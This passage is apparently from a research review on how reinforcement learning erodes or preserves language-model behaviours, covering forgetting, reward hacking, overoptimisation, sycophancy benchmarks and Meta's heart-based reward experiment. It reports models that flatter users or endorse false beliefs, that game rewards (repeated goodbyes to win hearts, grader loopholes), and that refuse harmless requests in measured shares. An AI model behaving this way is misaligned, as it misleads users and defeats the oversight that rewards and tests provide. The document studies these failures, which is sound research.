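Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on a mathematics benchmark and two safety datasets. The table shows the improvement on the trained task and the average drop on the other tests, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

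| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

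Both teams trace the difference to where the training answers come from. In SFT, the model learns from text written by something else, or by the model itself before training began. In reinforcement learning, it learns from answers it has just written, so each update adjusts the probabilities of answers it was already fairly likely to produce. When Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO, the trade-off between learning and forgetting hardly changed, except when they trained Llama models on instructions. When they used SFT but had the model write new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting went away.

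Shenfeld and colleagues disagree with Chen and colleagues about what determines how much a model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the old and new policies, measured on the new task. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in their language models. For the image experiment, they also worked out which correct labels would change the network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship did not always hold in their own experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger divergence on a new task should damage old abilities, or say whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

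Reinforcement learning can even repair some of what SFT damages. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained models to make 24 from the numbers on four playing cards. Training counted every jack, queen and king as 10, while one of the tests counted them as 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the changed rules peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the original rules kept improving. Reinforcement learning with PPO recovered part of the loss, but only if it started within a middle stretch of SFT, and it rarely exceeded the early peak. Before that stretch, the model succeeded too rarely to learn much from its rewards, and after it, nearly every answer succeeded, so the rewards again taught it little.

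### Whether keeping a skill means keeping a habit

These results show that reinforcement learning does not always erase behaviours it does not reward, but they are weaker evidence that a chat model will keep correcting its users.

One reason is that most of the tests measure ability. A model that has stopped correcting the coffee founder may still answer correctly when asked whether subscribers cancel. It still has the knowledge but no longer volunteers it when the user would rather not hear it. A benchmark with one right answer to each question mostly misses that change.

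The experiments also measure side effects on other tasks, where the reward never scored an answer. A reward for arithmetic puzzles, for example, doesn't score answers to history questions. In a chat model's training, however, the reward scores the conversations in which the model should be candid, and it may score candid answers lower. "Less forgetting than SFT" and the covariance theorem can both be true of the same model, because the first describes spillover from one task to another and the second describes the reward's direct effect on answers to the training prompts.

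The mathematics in *RL's Razor* allows for erosion. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward and under certain regularity conditions, reinforcement learning converges on the policy closest to the starting one among all those that always pass. If the model can represent any policy, that closest policy is the starting policy with the failed answers removed. With the reward for brevity, this means discarding every long answer, which cuts the rate of corrections from 40% to 25%, a loss of more than a third, even though no policy that always passes is closer to the starting one.

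A small divergence also does not guarantee that a rare behaviour survives. Suppose a model expresses doubt in 5% of its answers to a prompt, and training cuts that to 0.5%. This change can add as little as 0.035 to the KL divergence in the penalty, whereas raising the success rate on a task from 40% to 100% adds at least 0.92. Training can therefore remove nine-tenths of a rare behaviour with a small fraction of the divergence that learning the task requires, and the change would barely affect a measurement of total divergence.

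Averages over several tests have the same weakness, since they can hide a large drop on one test. When Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on instructions with GRPO, its scores on five other tests fell by an average of 3.4 points. If the tests counted equally, a 17-point drop on one and no change on the rest would give the same average. With REINFORCE, a simpler form of reinforcement learning, the average drop was 7.7 points.

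The experiments also test conduct, though. The two safety datasets measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and Jin and colleagues report separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, which are partly conduct too. They trained two Qwen models with SFT on worked reasoning problems and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table compares the SFT checkpoint that did best on tests outside the training material with the last SFT checkpoint and the final model.

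| Model and test | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, instruction-following | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| 7B, safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| 7B, truthfulness | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| 3B, instruction-following | 54.2 | 47.3 | 48.4 |
| 3B, safety | 65.9 | 59.6 | 62.5 |
| 3B, truthfulness | 59.9 | 49.4 | 52.9 |

No score fell during reinforcement learning, so none of this counts as erosion, but the recovery was uneven. The 7-billion-parameter model regained about three-quarters of its loss in truthfulness but almost none of its loss in instruction-following. Jin and colleagues' average over six outside tests fell from 55.3 to 51.1 and then rose to 54.6, a nearly complete recovery. Relying on that average would mislead anyone who needed the model to follow instructions.

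The research on forgetting gives reason to doubt that training on mathematics or code will badly damage a model's conversational manner as a side effect. It gives much less reason for doubt when the reward comes from conversations and scores one manner higher than another.

### Losses that spread through shared parameters

The covariance theorem treats the model's answers to each prompt as a distribution that training can adjust independently. In that idealised setting, a prompt that never appears in training keeps its starting behaviour. Real models compute every answer with the same parameters, so an update made for one prompt changes the answers to others.

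In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) study a small model in which this can be followed step by step. The model is a classifier that can express each of two answers in several wordings, much as a person can reply "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". It scores each wording by adding a part for its meaning and a part for its style, both of which depend on the prompt, and gives the wording with the highest score.

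Suppose this classifier has mastered one task and has no preference among wordings. It then learns a second task by SFT from a teacher that is always correct but favours certain wordings. Imitation raises the style scores of those wordings. Because the scores depend on general features of the prompt, they also rise on prompts from the first task, where a favoured wording of the wrong answer can now outscore every wording of the right one. Liang and colleagues prove that the classifier makes errors on both tasks for a limited period of training if the second task's prompts are off-centre on average and the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. Reinforcement learning with exactly computed updates and a reward for correctness alone causes no errors on either task.

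That protection depends on all correct wordings earning the same reward. The update rule changes the weights for each wording in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If one correct wording earned more than another, the style scores would start to drift in reinforcement learning too. The proof doesn't cover that case, but rewards for chat models are often higher for some styles, including warm or enthusiastic ones. The result therefore applies better to training on verifiable mathematics than to training on what users like. It also comes from a simple linear model with fixed representations of its prompts, so it shows that forgetting can happen this way, but not how much of the forgetting in a language model does.

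Shi and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning affects language models' habit of saying "I don't know". On the solvable training problems, the habit had a negative covariance with reward, and losing it did no harm. But the models also said "I don't know" less often on problems where it was the right response. On 600 unanswerable word problems written by people, one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model declined to answer 30% of the time before reinforcement learning and 8% afterwards.

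The loss also carried over to a different subject. Shi and colleagues tested the models on 1,032 factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. No such question appeared in training, yet all four models admitted ignorance less often afterwards, with final rates between 1% and 16%. When the researchers made a tenth of the training problems unsolvable, the rates rose instead, to between 35% and 99%, even though the added problems were all mathematical. Shared parameters spread both the loss of the habit and its return across subjects.

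The size of these changes should be interpreted with some care. Beforehand, the models admitted ignorance at most about 20% of the time on average across the unanswerable tests, and two of the four had never had instruction tuning. The argument's first premise, that SFT had made the behaviour likely, was therefore at best weakly true. The researchers also counted an answer as a refusal only if the model gave "I don't know" as its final answer, so pointing out the missing information and then guessing did not count. All the factual questions in the test were unanswerable, so it is hard to tell whether a model that refused 99% of them had learned to recognise such questions or had simply become reluctant to answer any factual question.

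Through the same mechanism, a right-or-wrong reward could harm calibration, the match between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right. Suppose that half of a model's answers to a training problem are correct, and that it sounds confident in 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The reward doesn't depend on tone, but if training eliminates the wrong answers, the share of confident answers rises from 60% to 80%. The added confidence is justified on that problem, because the model now gets it right. But if the model also starts to sound more confident on problems it still gets wrong, it becomes overconfident there. The figures are invented, and this is a deduction from the theorem, not a measurement.

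DeepSeek's language-mixing experiment is a more direct example of erosion, because rewarding language consistency was enough to prevent it. Consistency slightly reduced coding performance, so a slight negative covariance between consistency and the task reward could explain why the model drifted towards mixing languages when consistency wasn't rewarded.

### Erosion, forgetting, reward hacking and overoptimisation

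Several established terms describe losses that resemble erosion. Erosion is a fall in how often the model shows a wanted behaviour on the same prompts between the start and end of reinforcement learning, whatever its cause or course. The other terms specify something about the cause or course of a loss, so they can overlap with erosion and with each other.

Catastrophic forgetting can occur without a reward that disfavours the old ability, and it occurs in SFT, which has no reward. Forgetting would be a natural explanation if a model stopped correcting founders after training only on mathematics, whereas a model that stopped after training on thousands of business pitches with a reward that favoured flattery would have learned the behaviour that was rewarded. One way to distinguish the two is to check whether training included rewards for answers to relevant prompts, and which answers scored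 higher.

In reward hacking, the model exploits a loophole in the reward. For the coffee pitch, it might learn to add the phrase "customers may cancel" because an accuracy grader gives full marks to any answer containing it, while leaving the December figure at 500. Erosion requires no loophole, because a signal for polish is meant to give a polished rewrite a high score, and the problem is that nothing else in the reward counted enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly distinguish reward hacking from "negative side effects", in which designers leave out a feature that turns out to matter.

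In reward overoptimisation, the measured reward keeps rising as training continues, while the quality it stood for stops improving and then declines, as in the content recommender that went from 16 to 20 and then to 14.1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) closely relates research on reward hacking to work on Goodhart's law, the principle that optimising a stand-in for a goal can lead away from the goal. Erosion may follow the same path, but corrections with a negative reward gap can instead start to decline with the first update, with no earlier period in which more training helped.

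Overoptimisation and erosion call for different remedies. Reducing optimisation pressure limits both, but it also limits whatever else the training was meant to achieve. Giving a signal more weight can stop erosion, but it makes overoptimisation worse if the model has learned to exploit that signal.

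## What sycophancy is, and whether reward models pay for it

The coffee founder is an easy case because her December figure is wrong and the model has the knowledge to correct it. If she had written that some subscribers would cancel by December, agreeing with her would have been accurate, but a test that counted all agreement as sycophancy would still have penalised the model.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses a claim, a preference or a user's opinion of themselves that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early test of five commercial and open assistants, uses the word more loosely, for seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Shapira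 and colleagues use it more strictly, for agreement with a false belief that the user's message reveals. The Meta definition covers more than false beliefs, but applying it requires a judgement about when agreement is inappropriate.

### Hard cases

Bhattacharjee and colleagues first label the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of religion or values, or unverifiable because it concerns the user's own experience. Agreeing with a valid claim is not sycophantic, and strongly challenging one is the opposite fault, which they call inappropriate pushback.

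A user's taste isn't an error for the model to correct. If the founder likes an informal tone, the model can write informally, but her fondness for her pitch shouldn't change the answer when she asks whether it is any good. Sharma and colleagues tested whether users' opinions affect assistants' feedback by asking assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematical problems. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

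Suppose a woman whose father has just died writes that she can't sleep and that the house feels empty. A model should acknowledge her grief, and it has no reason to question her account, though nobody can verify it. If she adds that he would still be alive if she had phoned him that evening, a gentle reply that accepts this would be sycophantic. It wouldn't flatter her, but it would endorse a harsh belief about herself that nothing she has written supports. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition of sycophancy includes agreement with beliefs that unduly diminish the user as well as beliefs that inflate them.

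They want the model to engage respectfully with moral claims that rest on faith or values, without endorsing or challenging them. Where experts disagree about evidence, it should present both sides. Many real cases mix a justified grievance with a bad plan. In one of their examples, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months and the user's daughter has developed breathing problems. The user plans to open several accounts and wreck the landlord's ratings. The sycophantic reply treats this as sharing an honest experience. The better reply sympathises with the user's anger, recommends one truthful, detailed review, and points out that any others would be fake.

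A user might also be fond of a false belief, writing warmly that her grandmother's turmeric tea cures arthritis and that she is about to recommend it to her aunt in place of tablets. The assistant should be kind about it because of her affection, but it should still correct her because her aunt might stop taking her tablets.

These labels don't end disagreement about what counts as sycophancy, because some of it becomes disagreement about which label applies. Two people who disagree about whether a moral question is contested will also disagree about whether a model was sycophantic.

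Some movement towards a user's view is reasonable even when the user turns out to be wrong. *BASIL* (2025) treats a stated belief as evidence. Suppose a model gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and users make such claims twice as often when they are true as when they are false. Bayes' rule doubles the odds, which raises the probability to 46%. Moving to 46% is therefore justified, but a model that moves to 80% has deferred too much. The framework measures how far the model's estimate moves and whether it ends up further from what Bayes' rule requires. It also compares how the model responds when the user holds a belief and when a third party holds the same belief. If the two people are equally well informed, any extra movement towards the user looks like deference.

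### Warmth, politeness and honest error

An answer can be sycophantic without being warm. In another of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the mechanism by which vaccines cause autism. The sycophantic reply mentions various theories and a complex debate. It contains no praise, but it treats a settled question as open because the user assumed that vaccines cause autism. The reply about the landlord, by contrast, is warm and still challenges the plan. Supportive language counts against a model only if the answer endorses a claim it should have challenged, or challenges it too weakly.

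A model can also be sycophantic without stating any agreement. The smooth rewrite of the coffee pitch leaves out a concern that the model should have raised. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count omission as one of seven forms of sycophancy. The others are explicit agreement, hedged agreement, giving up a sound position under pressure, matching the user's certainty, needless deference, and false balance towards people who aren't in the conversation.

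Their taxonomy exempts text that the model ghostwrites for the user, but they also say their grading method can detect when a model drafts a document that exaggerates the user's qualifications. A sensible reading is that the pitch can argue the founder's case, but the model should tell her in its own voice that the December figure won't hold up.

If the model would have said that nobody cancels coffee subscriptions anyway, repeating the founder's figure would be an honest mistake. To distinguish such mistakes from sycophancy, a test has to establish what the model answers when the user has expressed no view. Sharma and colleagues used 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute to the right poet. When they named the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, the assistants frequently repeated the wrong name without correcting it.

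### SycoDrift and its grader

Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a language model as a grader to apply their definition at scale. The grader first records how valid the user's claim is, how open the user seems to disagreement, and how much harm would follow from wrongly agreeing or wrongly objecting. It then places the answer on a seven-point scale of agreeability, from strong challenge (0) through soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission and implicit validation to explicit validation (6). Fixed rules based on the claim's label and the type of response determine whether the answer is flagged for inappropriate agreement.

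Three of the paper's authors labelled 299 answers to check the grader, which matched their majority verdict on 275 (92%). In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged an answer as sycophantic that the majority had accepted. It flagged 52% of the answers overall, compared with the majority's 44%, so its absolute rates are probably too high. Even after the three labellers discussed their differences, one considered 46% of the answers sycophantic and another 37%. In a second check, the grader matched the agreed verdict of five experts on 92 of 99 answers.

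The grader does not check what the model believes, so it also flags a model that endorses a false claim out of ignorance. This matters less when researchers compare the same model on the same question under two conditions, because its ignorance should be much the same in both. But it makes comparisons between weak and strong models harder to interpret.

SycoDrift, the test set that goes with the grader, contains 3,298 messages that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in the voices of 953 synthetic users. They cover five subjects, seven kinds of pressure, two levels of stakes and three levels of openness to disagreement. In one message, a student has built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic about student housing and mental health. The essay is due in three days, and the student asks whether this is the right approach. The model should say that the evidence doesn't support the statistic.

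Given no information about the user beyond the message, 14 models inappropriately agreed 34.2% of the time on average when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and 14.0% of the time when the user invited disagreement.

None of the SycoDrift messages makes a valid claim, so a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score. A developer who used the set to reward candour would also need messages from users who are right.

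### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

Sharma and colleagues looked for a preference for sycophantic answers in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers compare pairs of answers. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being chosen. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

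Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters chose, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The regression has one coefficient for agreement, averaged over users who were right and users who were wrong, so it can't show whether raters liked agreement as much when the user was wrong.

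Sharma and colleagues also optimised answers against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they sampled many answers and kept the one the preference model scored highest, the results were less truthful than when they also added a request for truthful answers to the preference model's input. The preference model could evidently identify more truthful answers than the ones it scored highest without that request.

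Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap directly in three public reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user also expressed a view, for example by suggesting an answer or objecting to the model's correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. The supportive answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar across the three models, and slightly higher when the user objected than when the user suggested an answer.

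These gaps predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall when the researchers kept the highest-scoring of several answers, a procedure called best-of-N. The answers in that test came from a different model.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the prediction. The two instructions may have changed the answers' style as well as their position, and the researchers didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the prompts also don't clearly involve a false belief. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts were counted, part of the measured preference was for agreeing with users who weren't wrong.

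### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also identify which pattern in raters' choices produces a reward gap. They measure it with the mixed-pair bias statistic, which uses only pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, because only these can show which kind raters prefer. For each pair, they take the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer and convert it into the score difference that would explain it under the Bradley-Terry model, so 60% becomes +0.41, 50% becomes 0 and 1% becomes −4.6. The statistic is the average of these differences for one prompt. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data are plentiful, the reward model will score agreeing answers higher on average exactly when the statistic is positive.

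This statistic can differ from a majority vote. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth grovels and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but the statistic is −0.09 because the grovelling answer's losses imply a very low score. As with the charming rewrites, the sign of the average can also be the opposite of training's effect. In this example, if every correction has the same score, training with $\beta = 1$ already makes agreement more common.

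The statistic measures a bias towards whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for two users with opposite views on the same topic. Balancing a dataset between the two sides of a debate therefore doesn't remove the bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two sources of raters' bias toward agreement. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a major source, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They do not test this conjecture.

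### Meta's audit of three datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used their grader to test whether people prefer agreement when it is inappropriate. They examined three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four answers, and the researchers split these choices into pairs.

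The table shows how often the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the rejected one. The gap is the "more" column minus the "less" column. The last column gives the equivalent gap for answers that the grader flagged as inappropriate agreement.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
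| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

People preferred more agreeable answers on average, but often for good reason. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a valid claim, most clearly in Chatbot Arena, where the difference was 4.1 points.

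The pattern has large exceptions. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters who made invalid claims but seemed open to criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena voters often judge answers to their own questions, so their results on moral claims fit the conjecture about shared mistakes. However, the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it.

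The last column of the table makes the preference look weaker than it would be to a reward model. In 84.8% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, the grader flagged both answers or neither, so the choice gives no direct information about inappropriate agreement. In the rest, the flagged answer won 58% of the time (it won in 8.8% of all comparisons and lost in 6.4%). That is a score difference of 0.32, not far below the 0.41 in the coffee example. In the ideal solution with $\beta = 5$ and no other difference in reward, a model that initially agreed inappropriately 20% of the time would end up doing so 55% of the time. The same calculation gives 42% for Chatbot Arena and 21% for Community Alignment.

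These figures are rough because they pool all prompts, which can mislead in the same way as the 54% majority above, and because the flagged answers may have won for other reasons, such as better writing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train models on these datasets. But a two-point gap over all comparisons is compatible with a substantial change in behaviour, because most of the comparisons are ties and optimisation acts on the score difference.

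### How far the two findings agree

Results from both reward models and datasets are evidence that people don't generally prefer flattery. Shapira and colleagues found that agreement scored higher than correction on 30% to 40% of prompts, so correction scored at least as high on the other 60% to 70%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a small overall preference for inappropriate agreement, concentrated in certain datasets and kinds of claim.

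Beyond that, the numbers are hard to compare. One set gives the share of prompts on which a reward model favours agreement, however slightly, and the other gives differences between the answers people chose and those they rejected. Shapira and colleagues used deliberately opposed answers to factual questions, while the audit covered ordinary answers on many subjects.

A reward model can also favour agreement in more cases than the people whose choices it was trained on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, agreement may be rewarded for the right reasons, and the reward model may still learn to associate agreement in general with reward. If it can't detect the error in the founder's December figure, it may score agreement highly because of that association. The theory behind the mixed-pair statistic doesn't cover this problem, because it assumes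 a reward model with unlimited data and capacity. A reward model can therefore favour sycophancy even when an audit finds no such preference in its training data, so its preference for agreement doesn't prove that raters wanted it.

A minority of prompts is enough to cause a loss of candour, because the covariance theorem applies to each prompt separately. Shapira and colleagues also compared a public SFT model with a version trained further using PPO, and found the PPO version more sycophantic overall. They had not trained the PPO version themselves on the reward models they measured, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test.

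### Sycophancy that rose without a reward

Sycophancy may also have sources other than human preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also increased inappropriate agreement by changing an automated judge's grading instructions and by showing models a profile of the user. Another study increased it without reinforcement learning.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They define warmth as how strongly answers lead users to infer good intentions, friendliness and sociability. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in a warmer style, instructing it to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then trained the models on the rewritten answers using SFT.

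The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on plain questions, 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. Most of the increase appeared even without a stated belief to agree with, so only around four of the 11 points reflect sycophancy rather than general error.

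Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, concise style, changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one of them. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed most of the change. Instructing the original models to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

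A reward is therefore not necessary for sycophancy to rise. If a chat model becomes more sycophantic after its developers make it friendlier, the example answers could be the cause. Only comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning would show how much the reward contributed. Earlier rewards could still have played a part, as in Yang and colleagues' SFT results, because all five models had already been through instruction tuning, including GPT-4o, which wrote the warm answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human raters may have taught models to favour warmth over correctness, or that models may have learned the association from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to be kind.

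Either way, a reward for warmth alone could reduce candour, as the reward for brevity reduced corrections of the coffee pitch. Ibrahim and colleagues did not train any model with a warmth-only reward.

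## Rewards built from users' reactions and chosen personalities

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, one of the rewards Meta used to train a chat model predicted whether the user would give an answer a heart. This was close to a reward for warmth, since high-scoring answers were often empathetic messages and friendly farewells. Developers can build rewards from users' reactions or choices in several ways, which differ in whose preferences the model fits.

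### Whose preferences the reward fits

The simplest way to build a reward from users' reactions is to pool them and train one reward model to predict them, as Meta did with hearts and OpenAI did with thumbs ratings in the April 2025 update. Everyone then talks to the same chat model, including people who never react. This is personalisation only in a loose sense, because the chat model fits the average user who reacts rather than any individual.

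To train a selectable personality, the developer writes instructions for a style, such as playful or blunt, and rewards the model according to how well its answers under those instructions match that style. Two people who choose the same personality get the same behaviour, even if their tastes differ.

A per-user reward model fits one person. It has to work with very little data, since few people will compare hundreds of answers. *LoRe* (2025) deals with this by learning a small set of reward components from everyone's comparisons and then only a few weights for each new user $u$:

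$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{u,m}\,\phi_m(x,y).$$

Each $\phi_j$ is a shared component, and a few comparisons are enough to estimate the weights. Training a model on such rewards is harder. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) notes that giving each user a different mixture of rewards typically requires training a separate model for each mixture, and that several methods avoid this by reweighting the rewards when the model answers.

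Pooled and per-user rewards affect candour differently. Suppose that half of all founders choose the smooth rewrite of the coffee pitch over the correction 90% of the time, and the other half choose it 30% of the time. Together they choose it 60% of the time, as in the earlier example. A pooled reward with $\beta = 1$ cuts corrections from 40% to 31% for everyone. Per-user rewards cut them to 7% for the first half and raise them to 61% for the second, for an average of 34%. A test that reported only the average would therefore show per-user rewards producing a slightly more candid model, even though the model would almost never correct the people who least like being corrected.

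*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which mostly uses fewer than 25 comparisons per user, expects this kind of personalisation to amplify sycophancy. It presents this as a deployment risk, not a finding. The experimental evidence on training with users' reactions comes mainly from pooled rewards.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on an answer to add a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation on a friendly note. Meta chose hearts partly because they were associated with users coming back. New users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage points larger share of their first-day answers had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%. Cheerful users might both give more hearts and return more often, so neither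 figure shows that better answers brought people back.

The heart model learned from a million conversations, a tenth of which ended in a heart. On later conversations, it ranked an answer with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts when Meta tested those versions on real users. However, it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

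Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on the heart reward. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Meta then randomly assigned each user to one version and collected at least a million prompts per version.

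| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Meta's 95% confidence intervals are 19% to 37% for this gain and about 1% to 19% for the smaller one. The true intervals are probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though many users sent several.

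Meta reports that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but a reward score has no natural zero, so the differences in score are more informative than the percentages. Meta fitted the helpfulness model with the Bradley-Terry formula, under which an answer that scores 0.25 lower loses about 56% of comparisons. The aggressive version was therefore somewhat less helpful than the baseline, by a margin users might not notice in a single conversation.

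The models' manner changed more visibly. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models also tried to end conversations more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in answer after answer, even to gibberish.

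Both versions trained on hearts ended their answers with a question about half as often as the baseline. Meta's example is "How can I help you further?", which few users would miss. But a model can also use a question to correct a user gently, such as by asking the coffee founder how many subscribers she expects to lose. Meta's count does not separate these two kinds of question. In one of its sample conversations, a user is having a bad day. The baseline answer includes a question about what is on the user's mind, while the answer with the higher heart score drops that question and adds that tough times are temporary.

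This decline in questions resembles erosion, although Meta compared three finished models rather than one model before and after reinforcement learning. The models differed only in the weight given to the heart reward, so the comparison isolates that reward's effect. A weight of 0.1 reduced questions about as much as a weight of 0.3.

### Why helpfulness and safety rewards may not have protected candour

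Meta gave each reward model its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model scored answers to instructions and reasoning problems, the safety model scored answers to adversarial requests, and the heart model scored answers to prompts from real users. If only the heart model scored answers to the real users' prompts, the helpfulness reward could preserve candour in those answers only indirectly, through parameters shared with other tasks. In that case, giving the helpfulness reward more weight would not have changed which answers to those prompts scored highest.

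The heart model also gave lower scores to some valid refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal. Meta tried to filter such examples out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to compensate. The safety reward compensated only partly, and safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one.

Like a refusal, a correction is something the user did not want to hear, so rewarding hearts might discourage corrections too. Meta did not measure sycophancy in any of the three versions, and its results fit more than one outcome. A reward that barely distinguishes true answers from false ones has little direct effect on accuracy, so its effect on corrections depends on their tone. If the model's corrections were mostly blunt, the heart reward would have reduced them. It might not have reduced warm,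 encouraging ones, much as the reward for brevity did not reduce short ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later report from Meta on chat models in production, gives a more pessimistic account of users' reactions as rewards. It describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Their scores agreed well with those of an ordinary preference model, but the developers judged these models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

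One reason was the timing of the thumbs-up. Users often gave none when the model asked a clarifying question, but gave one later when they got a concrete answer, so the reward favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and pleasantries are common, and *CharacterFlywheel* links this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Other faults came from the context rather than the answer. The share of positive ratings varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the use. It could also rely on how satisfied the user had sounded before the answer.

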